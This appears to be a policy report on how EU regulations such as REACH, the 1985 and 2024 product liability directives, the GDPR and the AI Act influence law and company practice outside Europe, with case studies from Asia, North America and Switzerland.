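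Consultants and exporters call China's rules for new substances "China REACH", but the rules only partly follow the EU regulation. The 2010 version borrowed tests that increase with volume and mandatory risk assessment. However, *Reach-like regulations enacted globally* (2010), an article from the chemicals news service ICIS, pointed out that the authorities still ran the process and that it covered almost exclusively new chemicals. China had worried about REACH because many of its exporters were small firms that would struggle with registration. It set up a help desk for them, which addressed the problem for exports to the EU without imposing the same duties at home.

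### Japan took the aim and kept its own method

Japan had required an official evaluation of every new chemical since 1973, but the government had never finished assessing the older ones. In *Amendment of the Chemical Substances Control Law* (2009), Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry names REACH as part of the background to the reform, along with a treaty on persistent pollutants and a goal governments set at a 2002 UN summit to minimise the harm from chemicals by 2020.

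Since April 2011, companies in Japan that make or import more than a set amount of a substance have had to report the quantity each year. Officials use the reports to choose priority substances, may demand hazard data on those, and assess the risks themselves. Yoshiko Naiki, a legal scholar whose 2010 article Pasquier draws on, concluded that Japan had declined to adopt REACH's central requirement that industry assess the risks. She considered the reform closer to Canada's system of setting priorities, and attributed this partly to industry's role in drafting the reform.

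Canada is weak evidence of European influence because it published its list of priority chemicals in 2006, the year the EU adopted REACH, under a 1999 statute. By 2017, Canadian officials had found that 85% of the chemicals they evaluated could stay on the market without further steps. A government that expects such a result has some reason to doubt that every substance needs a full dossier.

Morpurgo (2013), in *The European Union as a Global Producer of Transnational Law*, argues that as more countries borrow REACH, it turns from a European law into a shared model for regulating risk. That describes Turkey and South Korea well, but Japan and Canada less well. Japan took up the idea that governments had neglected old chemicals, more than the law itself, and both countries had international commitments and statutes of their own moving them toward similar rules.

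### Britain and Switzerland

Britain has REACH mainly because it used to be an EU member. When its transition out of the EU ended on 1 January 2021, it kept the regulation as domestic law for England, Scotland and Wales and put the Health and Safety Executive in charge. Northern Ireland stayed under the EU's version. Britain lost access to the European agency's database, so companies have to resubmit their safety data to sell in Britain. In 2023 the government postponed the deadlines for resubmitting by three years.

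Switzerland adapted its chemicals act to EU law in 2004. According to Jenni, it did so because it wanted to extend its mutual recognition agreement with the EU to chemicals. Two years later, the EU replaced much of that law with REACH. Swiss law still does not require a REACH-style registration of existing substances. Swiss manufacturers who sell in the EU have to register there through an importer or representative, as the company in Busan does.

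### Why Congress reformed American law without registration

The United States had regulated chemicals since 1976 under the Toxic Substances Control Act, which left it to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to show that an existing chemical was dangerous. In 2009 the American Chemistry Council, which had led the fight against REACH, endorsed reforming the act. Pasquier attributes this partly to REACH. By 2009 most large American producers had already set up systems to meet the first European registration deadline, in November 2010.

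The industry held out against a Democratic bill until the 2010 elections produced a friendlier Congress, which does not fit the simple story that exporters ask for European rules at home. Pasquier thinks the bill would probably have passed in 2009 or 2010 if the companies had signalled to moderate senators that they could live with it. The eventual bargain gave the EPA stronger powers to review existing chemicals and order tests, with higher fees from industry. In return, final EPA decisions would override conflicting state rules. The House approved the final text by 403 votes to 12, and President Obama signed it on 22 June 2016.

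American companies would have wanted protection from differing state laws even if REACH had never existed. On this report's scale of outcomes, the 2016 act falls somewhere between copied principle and independent convergence.

No Democratic bill had proposed European-style registration, and scientists at the EPA preferred to start from evidence of risk. When John Graham, an academic who had served in the Bush administration, suggested that industry should produce the data and carry out the risk assessments, environmentalists objected, although in Brussels the same arrangement had been seen as making polluters pay. Senator Barbara Boxer compared the idea to a fox guarding the henhouse. Richard Denison of the Environmental Defense Fund, who admired REACH, said it would reduce the EPA to a "rubber stamp".

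### Using European data elsewhere

A toxicity study costs the same however many governments use it, so companies that have paid for a REACH dossier can reuse it cheaply abroad. In 2010, Dow Chemical announced that its work for REACH would become the basis of a voluntary standard for managing chemical risks across its global business. This was a statement of intent that would need checking against what Dow did afterwards, but such a standard is the sort of de facto effect that Bradford's theory predicts.

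Ownership limits the reuse of European data, because the studies belong to the companies that commissioned them, and firms that share a European registration have often bought the right to use the data only for that registration. This is one reason Britain, with an almost identical law, has found it hard to rebuild the European database. In practice, a foreign regulator gets the data if its own law requires companies to hand it over or if the owners agree.

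### How far this carries over to AI liability

The company in Busan must pay for its dossier before it sells anything in France, and it can reuse the dossier if South Korea passes a similar law. Liability law requires no dossier, so the maker of the insulin app would not have that head start over its rivals at home.

REACH is therefore a precedent only for the AI Act's testing and documentation duties, and an optimistic one even for those. Siegmann and Anderljung expected countries that trade heavily with the EU to be especially likely to copy the rules for high-risk systems, and Turkey and South Korea fit that expectation in the case of REACH. But REACH registration applies to nearly every chemical sold in quantity, whereas they reported an estimate that high-risk systems would make up 5 to 15% of the EU's AI market. Fewer foreign companies would therefore have European paperwork to reuse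 under the AI Act.

The accidents are the part of the Korean case that also applies to liability. A country whose citizens have been injured by AI systems may want them compensated regardless of what it exports to Europe, and the 2024 Directive would be a convenient text to copy.

Japan and the United States refused to put the burden of proof on industry. This suggests that countries copying the Directive might drop its presumptions of defect and causation, which also move part of that burden onto companies. The evidence is weaker for the United States, where environmentalists rejected Graham's proposal because companies would have judged the safety of their own products. Under the Directive, a court decides and the presumptions favour the injured person, so campaigners would not have that reason to object, and opposition would come mainly from companies.

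## Product liability: what became of the 1985 Directive abroad

Strict product liability, unlike REACH, began in American courts. European governments adapted it in the 1985 Directive, and countries in Asia and elsewhere then copied the European version. The 1985 Directive is the closest precedent for the 2024 Directive because both cover the same subject and neither gives countries that copy it easier access to the EU market.

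### From California to Europe

In 1944 the Supreme Court of California upheld an award to a waitress injured when a Coca-Cola bottle exploded in her hand. Most of the judges inferred that the bottler had been careless. Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but argued that manufacturers should be liable even when they had not been careless, because they can anticipate dangers that their customers cannot and can spread the cost of injuries across everyone who buys the product. The court adopted his view in 1963 in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*, a case about a man struck on the forehead by a piece of wood that flew out of a home power tool. Two years later the American Law Institute, a private body that summarises state law, published a similar rule, which most state courts later adopted.

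Europeans had their own reasons to want such a rule. Thalidomide, a sedative that many women took in pregnancy, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, and their families struggled to prove that its makers had been careless. Max-EuP's *Product Liability*, an entry in an encyclopedia of European private law, credits the American debate with a lasting influence on what followed. Bussani, Sebok and Infantino (2022), in *Products Liability*, trace a transatlantic dialogue from the 1960s to the Directive. *Strict Liability in the European Union* (2000) goes further, claiming that European supporters of strict liability knew Traynor's opinions and adopted his reasoning wholesale, especially on fairness and spreading costs.

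It adds that supporters of the American model did not dominate the debate, and the Directive's limits on compensation reflect this. Member states could cap a producer's total liability for identical items with the same defect, and victims had to bear the first 500 ecus (the euro's predecessor) of any property damage. The two systems also treat shops differently. American product liability grew out of the liability of sellers, as a paper for an expert hearing at Japan's Cabinet Office (内閣府, 2025) explains, so American shops can be strictly liable for what they sell. Under the Directive, a shop is normally liable only if it cannot name the producer or its own supplier. These differences help show which model a later law followed.

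### Who copied it, and how soon

In *Product Liability* (2014), a University of Sydney policy digest for the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), law professor Luke Nottage listed the Asia-Pacific laws and how they differed from the Directive.

| Jurisdiction | Year passed | Years after the Directive | Main departures from the 1985 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 1992 | 7 | The consumer regulator can sue for victims |
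| Philippines | 1992 | 7 | Covers services; maker must prove safety; no development-risk defence |
| China | 1993 | 8 | Victim must link abnormal performance to the harm; double damages |
| Taiwan | 1994 | 9 | Maker must prove safety; triple damages for wilful misconduct |
| Japan | 1994 | 9 | Covers business property |
| Malaysia | 1999 | 14 | Tied to a guarantee of acceptable quality |
| Indonesia | 1999 | 14 | Covers services |
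| South Korea | 2000 | 15 | Covers business property |
| Cambodia | 2007 | 22 | Covers business property |
| Thailand | 2008 | 23 | Maker must prove safety; triple damages; no express development-risk defence |

Brazil adopted a strict liability rule earlier than any of them, in its Consumer Defence Code of 1990. Siegmann and Anderljung add Russia, Israel and Quebec to the list of places that used the Directive as a blueprint. Member states had to transpose the Directive by 1988, but France did so only in May 1998, after Australia, the Philippines, China, Taiwan and Japan had all passed their own laws.

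Most departures from the 1985 Directive make the law stricter. That is surprising given the history of REACH, in which Japan declined to make industry prove that its products were safe. In product liability, several Asian governments moved the burden of proof decades before the EU did. South Korea joined them in 2017 with an amendment that makes courts presume a defect once the injured person shows that she was using the product normally, that the harm came from something under the manufacturer's exclusive control, and that such harm does not ordinarily happen without a defect.

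Japan's act reflects both domestic demand and copying from the Directive. More than 5,000 people there had claimed that medicines containing clioquinol gave them a disease of the nervous system. A group of scholars led by Sakae Wagatsuma published an outline of a product liability law in 1975, ten years before the Directive, but parliament did not legislate until 1994, when it had the European text to work from. Japanese courts judge a defect by the product's characteristics, its foreseeable use and the time of delivery, much like the Directive's list of the product's presentation, its reasonably expected use and the time it went into circulation. Both laws set a ten-year limit on claims and generally exempt retailers from strict liability.

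Nottage (2007), in *Japan*, concludes that the Japanese and Australian statutes are based on the Directive. According to a Cabinet Office (2025) summary, the drafters of Japan's act presented it as sharing the features of European laws and taking account of international harmony. On the four-outcome scale, this is good evidence of a copied principle. The legal scholar Kristie Thomas likewise concluded that the Directive had influenced China's product liability law more than the American model had, according to the abstract of her article reprinted on the blog barnoldlaw (2015).

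Trade with Europe does not explain these choices well. In the 1990s Japan, South Korea and Taiwan each exported more to the United States than to any other country, yet all three took the European model of product liability. This pattern is only suggestive, because nobody seems to have tested the liability statutes with statistics like those Bradford and colleagues applied to competition law. But it fits the idea that liability law spreads through legal culture and the timing of domestic reform.

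Some places with strong trading links never followed the Directive. In the late 1990s, the Law Reform Commission of Hong Kong's *Civil Liability for Unsafe Products* compared it with the laws of Britain, China, Japan and Australia and with a central compensation fund on New Zealand's model. In Hong Kong, an injured person suing a manufacturer in tort still has to prove carelessness, according to The Legal 500, a guide to law firms and national laws. The same is true in Singapore and in the Canadian provinces other than Quebec.

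### Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein

Siegmann and Anderljung also report that Iceland, Liechtenstein, Malta, Norway and Switzerland adopted the Directive voluntarily and at the same time as the EU. This is only partly right. Norway passed its act in December 1988, when nothing obliged it to, and Iceland followed in 1991, while negotiating the EEA agreement. That agreement, signed in May 1992, requires members to adopt the Directive under its third annex. Liechtenstein legislated later that year. Switzerland copied the Directive voluntarily, but eight years after the EU adopted it. Malta has been bound as an EU member since 2004.

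Norway's first act is therefore a case of voluntary copying, Iceland's is a doubtful one, and Liechtenstein's looks like preparation for the EEA agreement. Since that agreement took effect, in 1994 for Norway and Iceland and 1995 for Liechtenstein, none of the three has been free to abandon the rules. The EU has also marked the 2024 Directive as relevant to the EEA, so they will have to adopt it once the EEA's joint committee adds it to the agreement. Their adoption will then be no more evidence of the Directive's appeal abroad than adoption by the member states.

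### Why Europe's version won, and how little came of it

Mathias Reimann attributed the European model's victory to the Directive's short, widely translated text and the bad reputation of American litigation. Of the first reason, he wrote, "Foreign drafters might have just adopted whatever they understood." The second reason matters more for what happened next, which is that the model produced few lawsuits. That should not have surprised governments if they preferred the model because it promised fewer lawsuits and smaller awards.

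Reimann's *Product Liability in a Global Context* (2003) argues that the Directive won a hollow victory, because it transformed the law on the books around the world but in most countries changed neither the kind nor the number of lawsuits over defective goods. Even in Europe, the Commission's 2001 report mentioned barely a hundred court decisions in fifteen years, or about seven a year for all the member states together.

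An earlier study for the Commission found only three reported cases, according to FindLaw's *International Product Liability Laws*. In one, in Lübeck, Germany, a man claimed that Advent candles gave off oily particles that damaged his flat and furniture. He sued the shop, which had given him an unclear and incorrect answer when he asked who made the candles.

The small number of cases under the Directive may understate how many victims received money, because the Directive left existing national law in place and injured people often found that law more useful. The University of Sydney's *Comparing Consumer Product Safety Law for New Markets and Technologies* (2019) collects national experts' explanations. German claimants could not recover for pain and suffering under the Directive-based law until an amendment in 2002, so many had little reason to use it. Italian lawyers could rely on familiar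 provisions of the Civil Code that already reversed the burden of proof. French victims could attach their claims to criminal proceedings, which made evidence easier to get. Dutch law was predictable enough to encourage settlements. The Commission has treated the small number of court cases as a sign that the Directive works.

The same pattern appeared in Asia. LawFuel's *A landmark survey of the Asian-Pacific region* reported that Jocelyn Kellam, an Australian lawyer, feared a decade of reform had created the conditions for American-style litigation and planned to investigate. The resulting survey of suppliers, insurers and lawyers, conducted from 2005 to 2007, found only small increases in claims. Respondents also reported more settlements, but they attributed much of the increase to better access to legal advice and to changes in the media and general culture. These findings reflect respondents'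 impressions rather than counts of cases, though the few counts available are consistent with them. By the end of 1999, more than four years after Japan's product liability act took effect, claimants had brought at least twenty known suits under it, and courts had decided at least five.

Thailand is the best test of whether a stricter text helps, because its law favours victims more than the Directive does. Court officers help claimants, who pay no court costs, and trials are supposed to end within three months. Yet the University of Sydney digest counted only six reported claims, four about drinks and two about cars, in the first years after the act took effect in February 2009. The consumer protection board announced that it would sue a Japanese carmaker on behalf of one victim but never did, probably because the parties settled. Sakda Thanitcul, a Thai law professor, thought that the act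 had made manufacturers more willing to negotiate. Such settlements are a real benefit that Reimann's measure misses, but six claims is very few for a country of more than 60 million people, even if many others went unreported.

Reimann's verdict is also more than twenty years old. The Legal 500's *The Evolving Landscape of Product Liability Across the UK and EU* reports a rise in collective claims over medical devices, medicines and cosmetics in Britain and several EU countries, partly because investors now finance lawsuits. The Directive did not provide this funding, which supports the view that procedure and funding matter more than the liability rule. *Products liability in the European Union* (2025), by a British-based writer in the American trial lawyers' magazine Advocate, says the Directive's promise to spare victims from proving fault "has rarely worked", and its subtitle calls the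 new regime "fool's gold".

The 2024 Directive's rules on evidence address one cause of the low numbers. A foreign law that copied the Directive without these rules would not help a claimant who cannot obtain the developer's test results.

### Whether liability makes companies more careful

A liability law that produces few lawsuits could still prevent injuries if companies feared it enough. *Does Tort Deter?* (van Rooij and Brownlee, 2021) assessed published reviews of research on whether liability prevents harm. The reviews were inconclusive in every field except the liability of company directors to shareholders, where executives took more risks when insurance protected them from lawsuits.

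Most of this research compares places or periods with different liability rules. Some American states, for example, have replaced lawsuits over car accidents with no-fault insurance, under which drivers pay less for the harm they cause. If liability deters careless driving, road deaths should rise after the change. Six studies found an increase of 2% to 15%, and five found no effect. Research on medical negligence mostly found that care did not get worse when states capped the damages patients could win.

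The evidence on products is the thinnest, with just two studies covered by a 1992 review. Even the better-studied fields fit the question badly, because most of the research is American and measures what happens when liability falls, whereas a country that copies the Directive is raising it. Later work may also change the picture, since Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black found that hospital patients suffered more preventable harm after several American states capped damages. Still, a review of their paper on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, called the answer to the general question so far "maddeningly inconclusive".

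One reason for the weak results may be that wrongdoers seldom pay. Research on crime suggests that the chance of punishment matters more than its severity, and that punishment starts to deter only when that chance exceeds roughly 25 to 40%, depending on the crime. Only 2 to 3% of patients injured by medical negligence file a claim, and about half of those receive money, so the chance of paying for a negligent injury is little more than 1%.

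This changes the calculation for the developer described earlier, which could spend €30 million to halve the harm its model causes. Worldwide strict liability would save it €50 million only if every victim collected in full. If some victims never claim, the saving shrinks in proportion, and it no longer covers the cost of the precaution once less than 60% of the harm is compensated. At the claim rate for medical negligence, the developer would save well under €1 million. AI companies may face more claims than doctors do, particularly if one error injures thousands of people and they sue together. But even if many countries copied the rule, developers would have too little financial reason to take such precautions unless victims could use it.

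Laboratory evidence on whether liability changes behaviour is mixed. Cardi, Penfield and Yoon (2012), in *Does Tort Law Deter Individuals?*, gave some 700 first-year law students descriptions of risky behaviour and asked how likely they were to take part. The threat of criminal punishment made them much more cautious, while the threat of a lawsuit had no significant effect. In another experiment, which van Rooij and Brownlee describe, players could claim damages from one another. Ordinary compensation did not maintain cooperation, but tripling the damages or making claims likely enough to succeed did. The multiple damages in Taiwanese, Chinese and Thai law may therefore affect behaviour more than the Directive's wording does, but only if people sue.

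On the other side, *Laws and Norms* reports an experiment in which participants could gain by imposing losses on strangers. Liability rules made them behave better even when enforcement was too weak to give them a financial reason to, and strict liability seemed to work better than a negligence rule. If companies respond similarly, a rarely used statute could still do some good by establishing that a developer owes compensation for the harm it causes. But none of these experiments involved firms, and students in a laboratory are poor stand-ins for a firm deciding how much to spend on testing.

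A government thinking of copying the 2024 Directive can therefore be fairly confident that doing so will strengthen the position of people who do sue or negotiate. It has much less reason to expect the statute alone to make AI safer. Nottage advised ASEAN governments to pass strict liability laws but also to add specialist courts, lawsuits by regulators, class actions and easier funding for claimants. The Directive provides none of these, so a country that copied it would have to create them itself.

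### Japan reviews its copy

Japan has begun to examine the new Directive much sooner than it copied the old one. The government summarized the 2024 text in June 2025, less than seven months after the EU published it. In December the Consumer Commission (消費者委員会, 2025), which advises the government on consumer policy, questioned the lawyer Masato Nakamura and the law professor Tsuneo Matsumoto about the state of the Product Liability Act. The Consumer Affairs Agency has separately done research and held hearings on what the Directive means for the act, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026).

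On 22 June 2026 the Consumer Commission (2026) took more evidence, from the Consumer Affairs Agency and the manufacturer Iris Holdings. A week later it heard from a risk consultant at the insurer Sompo's group and a lawyer who handles product cases. Both hearings were part of its monitoring of the government's consumer plan, not the drafting of a bill. A second passage in the Chambers guide describes the act as under review. Parliament has amended the act only once since 1994, to change the time limits for claims.

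A revision of Japan's act would need to change a good deal. The act covers manufactured or processed movable property, which excludes software and AI, according to the June 2026 edition of Chambers. But most German commentators already thought the 1985 Directive covered software, according to Clemens Danda's chapter in the volume by Ebers and colleagues. Japan also left out the Directive's rule that makes suppliers liable if they cannot identify the producer, which would be useful against online sellers.

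If the insulin app injures a man in Osaka, he cannot sue under the act and has to prove negligence under the Civil Code. If the same software runs inside an insulin pump, he can sue the pump's manufacturer under the act. But Yamada, Komori and colleagues (2026) point out in *Product Liability and Safety 2026* that the act imposes no liability for failing to supply an update that became necessary after delivery.

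Japan's economy ministry has taken a different route for now. On 9 April 2026 it published a guideline on how existing civil liability rules apply to the use of AI. It reviews what the EU has done, starting with the European Parliament's 2017 recommendations on robots. But a guideline only interprets the law. It can help a judge decide what care a company should have taken, but a claimant must still prove that the company took too little.

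### Countries that already have parts of the new Directive

Other countries that adopted strict liability have less to gain from the 2024 Directive than Japan does. Australia's consumer law has explicitly covered computer software since 2011, and its courts can already order companies to hand over documents before trial. In October 2024 the Australian Treasury began consulting on whether that law suits AI. Brazil's code has covered immaterial goods since 1990, and it lets judges shift the burden of proof in a consumer's favour. If either country holds an AI company strictly liable, the result may resemble what the Directive would produce, but the Directive will have had little influence on it.

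Taiwan already makes manufacturers prove that their products were safe, which is more than the new Directive requires. South Korea's position on software is closer to Japan's, because its act also covers only manufactured or processed movables. But the 2017 presumption makes it easier for victims to prove their claims in South Korea than in Japan. If South Korea adopted the EU text, victims would have a clear claim over a phone app and a right to ask for evidence. After Japan, South Korea is therefore the country most likely to find the text useful.

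Siegmann and Anderljung expected countries with laws based on the 1985 Directive to find EU rules on AI liability easiest to copy. Japan's review is the clearest sign so far that they may be right, though a modest one. The spread of the 1985 Directive gives little reason to expect more by now. Even Brazil took five years to adopt a law based on it, while Australia took seven and South Korea fifteen. The same delays after the 2024 Directive would mean new laws in 2029, 2031 and 2039.

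If Japan does legislate, it may well add software to the definition of a product and leave out the duty to disclose evidence. That duty would give product claimants a right that other Japanese litigants lack. Without it, the man in Osaka would have a strict liability claim against the app's developer but would have to find the defect himself.

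## What companies do outside the EU when EU rules bind them inside it

The man in Osaka would not have to wait for Japan's parliament to act if the app's developer changed its product to comply with EU law and shipped the same version to Japan. The 2024 Directive is too new for us to know whether developers will do this. The best-measured precedent is the GDPR, which imposed new duties on websites around the world on the same day, 25 May 2018, so researchers could compare what the sites did before and after.

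### Fewer trackers, for a while

Most websites load material from other companies' servers, such as adverts, videos and visitor counters. Each request can tell the other company something about the visitor, and some servers reply with a cookie, a small file that lets the company recognise the device later. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) tracked these requests on 110,706 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect until six months after. The average site contacted about 16 outside domains, about seven of which set cookies.

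A company in the EU must follow the GDPR for all its users, but a company elsewhere must follow it only for its users in the EU. Peukert and colleagues therefore sorted the sites by the location of their owners and audiences. About 62% had neither an owner nor an audience in the EU, so the regulation did not apply to them.

| Owner | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Change in outside domains contacted | Change in domains setting cookies |
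|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | Elsewhere | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Elsewhere | EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Elsewhere | Elsewhere | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The percentages measure the sudden drop when the GDPR took effect, after accounting for a long-term rise in the use of such services. Sites outside the law's reach changed about 30% as much as fully European ones.

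The drop did not last. By November 2018 the sites in the bottom row were contacting more outside domains than before the GDPR, and their cookie use had returned to its earlier level by October. Cookie use then fell again in all four groups at about the time Apple's Safari and Mozilla's Firefox began blocking tracking cookies, so browser makers may have contributed more to that later fall than the EU did.

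Some of the sites in the bottom row may also have been unsure whether the GDPR applied to them. It covers foreign sites that target people in the EU, but in 2018 nobody knew how strictly regulators would interpret targeting. Most of the reduction came from less popular sites, while the 599 sites in the world's top 1,000 barely reacted. This fits legal caution, since deleting a tracker costs a small site less than legal advice on whether the law applies.

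### One privacy policy, two sets of rights

Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024), in *Filling the Void*, compared the privacy policies on firms' American and European websites and found that 75% of the firms used the same policy for both. They concluded that the cost of running different standards within one firm could explain this.

NYU Law's *Catching Spills*, an interview with the two law professors, reports a sample of 177 firms. Firms were more likely to give Americans the protections that were cheap to provide, and the strongest predictor of a spillover was a physical presence in the EU. Marotta-Wurgler suggests that European staff persuade their American colleagues to take the GDPR seriously. Another possible reason is that the GDPR binds an EU-based business for all its users, so a firm with an office in Dublin may be less certain that its American users fall outside the law.

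Frankenreiter (2022) asked more narrowly whether Americans received the rights that Europeans did. He collected weekly copies of 693 websites' privacy policies from late 2017 to October 2019. Of these sites, 357 were among the most visited in the United States and had operators outside the EU. Between April and July 2018, half of the 357 added at least 10% new text to their policies, compared with 6% in a comparable period the previous winter, but 133 added nothing.

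His project with a co-author also included a hand count, for a random 150 of the American sites, of how many of nine GDPR requirements each policy met, such as telling users they can have their data deleted. In October 2018 the average policy met 3.0 of the nine for European users and 1.2 for American users. Ten sites' policies met more than half of the requirements for Americans, while 52 did so for Europeans. Frankenreiter's earlier version of the study, *The Missing “California Effect” in Data Privacy Law*, adds that 70 of the sites had strengthened their policies since April, and that 52 of those 70 treated Europeans better.

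Amazon rewrote its European privacy policies in May 2018 and left its American policy unchanged. Pinterest showed all users the same policy, which limited the rights to see, correct and delete data to users in the European Economic Area.

The Pinterest case explains much of the apparent conflict between these studies. Someone comparing texts would record one policy for everybody, while someone counting rights would record two classes of user. The studies also use different samples. Frankenreiter compared 67 pairs of American and European policies from the same services and found that 33 of the services had added noticeably more new text to the European one. But all 67 ran a separate European site, so they had already done part of the work of treating Europeans differently.

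The type of change also matters. A company can limit a right to Europeans with one sentence, but removing a tracker means rebuilding the page. Frankenreiter suggests that this is why tracking fell worldwide while American users gained few rights. His method would miss a company that quietly collected less data from everyone, or one that promised equal treatment but didn't provide it, as Facebook did when it switched on facial recognition automatically for users outside the EU.

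### Why some companies extended the rights to everyone

Among the 70 sites that had strengthened their policies, Frankenreiter found that those with more traffic were more likely to treat everyone alike. He estimated that chance at 24% for a shopping site with about 22 million visits a month and 40% for one with 113 million. The share of visitors who came from the EU made no detectable difference. If the cost of keeping two versions drove these decisions, the sites with the most users outside the EU should instead have been the most likely to keep separate versions.

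A dating site with 22 million visits had an estimated chance of 81%. Dating site customers have strong reasons to care about privacy, while telling Europeans from Americans is not unusually expensive for these sites. This suggests that, in the formula for choosing between one version and two, what foreign customers will pay for the safer product matters more here than the cost of keeping a second version. Large companies may also have hoped to persuade American politicians that a privacy law was unnecessary. The estimates are rough because they are based on only 70 sites.

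A company that extends rights by choice can also take them back. In April 2018 Airbnb's American policy let any user ask the company to erase their personal information. By January 2019 the company offered full deletion only "in certain jurisdictions".

Davis told NYU Law that voluntary spillovers might give Congress something to build on, or take away the pressure to act. Frankenreiter's large companies would presumably prefer the second outcome. It is also unclear how much copying EU law into national law adds to what companies already do. *Automated Boilerplate* (2025), a study of Swiss websites before and after Switzerland aligned its privacy law with the GDPR in 2023, points out that there is little evidence on the effects of such copying.

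### Who mentions the AI Act

The first broad figures on how companies behave under the AI Act come from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which gathered data on 2,973 companies. Hajdari reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* that 47% of the companies that cite the Act in their governance disclosures are headquartered outside the EU. The foundation calls this a Brussels Effect, though one that is "not yet broad-based".

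Only about 205 of the 2,973 companies, or about 7%, had a formal AI governance framework that referred to the Act. A formal framework existed at 13% of the companies, and 53% of those referred to the Act. About 96 of the 205 are outside the EU, including roughly 34 in the United States.

The 47% also means little without the share of all 2,973 companies that are based outside the EU. If that share were 80%, about 4% of non-EU companies would cite the Act, compared with 18% of EU companies, which would suggest that the Act's influence is much weaker outside the EU.

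A citation is also weak evidence of changed conduct because the Act binds foreign companies whose AI systems are used in the EU. An American company that cites it may only be describing its legal duties there. Hajdari's article opens by saying that nearly half the citing companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but later explains that the Act reaches far beyond the EU. IT firms make up nearly 40% of the non-EU companies that cite it, and communications and financial firms another 29%. Many companies in these sectors have European customers.

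A company's citation of the Act also doesn't show whether it treats users in Toronto as it treats users in Lyon. The privacy studies found that many American companies rewrote their policies without giving Americans new rights. The Brussels Times opinion article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* is optimistic about the Act's reach but accepts that companies can mention the Act without protecting people any better. It also notes that some American firms responded to earlier EU laws by redesigning only their European services.

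The foundation's data on company practices are less encouraging than the citations. Only 12.4% of the companies require a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those that do have not worked out how to do it. The cost formula predicts that companies will confine this kind of duty to the EU. The data are not yet a test of that prediction, because the figure covers companies both inside and outside the EU and the Act's duties for high-risk systems have not begun.

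### The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The Code of Practice should be more informative than a citation because its signatories promise to do specific things. The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but no Chinese developer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act, but it is still bound by the Act.

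According to the foundation, American companies aligned with the Code to keep their access to the European market. That explains what they do for Europe, but whether people outside Europe benefit depends on which parts of the work a developer can limit to Europe.

The Code's safety duties apply to a model rather than to its users, so testing done for Europe also covers customers elsewhere. The internal organisation that the Code requires is just as hard to limit to Europe. The European Commission reads Commitment 8 as covering both the four risk roles and the duty to promote a healthy risk culture, and a company could hardly have a healthy risk culture for its European sales alone. But a developer can set the filters and monitoring around a model differently for each country, and it has no EU obligations for a model that it never offers there.

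The safety frameworks of the largest signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, also apply worldwide, in the sense that they define safeguards by what a model can do, such as help someone build a biological weapon, and not by where its users live. But Anthropic and OpenAI published their first versions in 2023 and Google in May 2024, before the Code existed, so the EU did not cause them. Since January 2026 California's transparency law for frontier developers has also required such frameworks, so any later change is harder to attribute to the EU.

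It would therefore be better evidence of a European effect if developers adopted a specific practice from the Code that they had not used before. For example, a developer might create the four risk roles after signing and apply them to models it does not sell in Europe.

### Products that Europeans get late, altered or not at all

Some companies launch late in Europe or stay away. The Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* (2025) gives examples. Meta launched Threads, its rival to X, later in the EU than elsewhere because of limits on combining users' data. Apple at first withheld its AI features from EU customers, then released them on European iPhones in spring 2025. OpenAI suspended ChatGPT in Italy after the Italian privacy regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data.

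Meta has gone further with some AI models. From September 2024, its licences for the Llama models that handle images gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU, though anyone else could download them.

Other companies have changed their products only in Europe. After EU competition cases, Microsoft produced editions of Windows without its own media player or browser, and Google changed its shopping results. Meta offers its subscription alternative to targeted advertising on Facebook and Instagram only in Europe. Apple, by contrast, is replacing its iPhone connector worldwide after the EU required a common charger.

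The think tank argues that customers' opinion of the change helps explain the difference. A company looks bad if it gives Europeans a better product and denies it to everyone else, but it has no reason to spread a change that annoys people. In the formula, the amount that foreign customers will pay for the European version can be negative, as is probably the case when a consent screen interrupts every session.

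Europe's market still gives companies a strong reason to return. The EU accounts for about 30% of the world's services imports, and Meta and Apple earn 22% and 24% of their revenue in Europe. A manufacturer that finds EU rules too strict can try to sell the same goods elsewhere. An online service can usually supply extra users anywhere at almost no cost, so leaving Europe doesn't free it to sell more in other markets and replace the lost revenue. This helps explain why companies have not followed through on many threats to withdraw.

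Companies also have an incentive to blame regulation for delays that have other causes. The cases above mostly involve privacy and competition rules, so they are only indirect evidence about the AI Act or liability. But a developer worried about European injury claims could respond in the same way. The maker of the insulin app, for example, could switch off dose recommendations in the EU and keep them everywhere else.

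### Signs of liability law in contracts, insurance and updates

Liability law has no code for companies to sign, so researchers would have to look for its effects in contracts, insurance policies and products. No study can yet compare products from before and after the 2024 Directive, because it has not taken effect.

Contracts are the easiest part of a company's response to observe. A developer can comply with the Directive's ban on liability caps by writing separate terms for Europe. OpenAI had separate terms by 2024 for users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. A researcher could use Frankenreiter's method, downloading the terms each week and recording which users' terms cap damages or disclaim responsibility for advice. If companies behave as they did over privacy, most will drop the caps only for Europeans.

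Insurance is harder to interpret. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in liability policies from January 2026. The exclusions show that insurers worry about AI claims, but the risk of American lawsuits is enough to explain that worry. There would be evidence of a European effect if an insurer charged more to cover sales in the EU, or covered a developer only if it kept the records that a European court might ask for. Premiums and individual policies are usually confidential, so researchers would need insurers' help to find such evidence.

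Showing a warning to every user costs almost nothing. The app's maker could tell all users to check an unusually large dose with a nurse, and would have little reason to hide that message from patients in Toronto unless it drove customers away.

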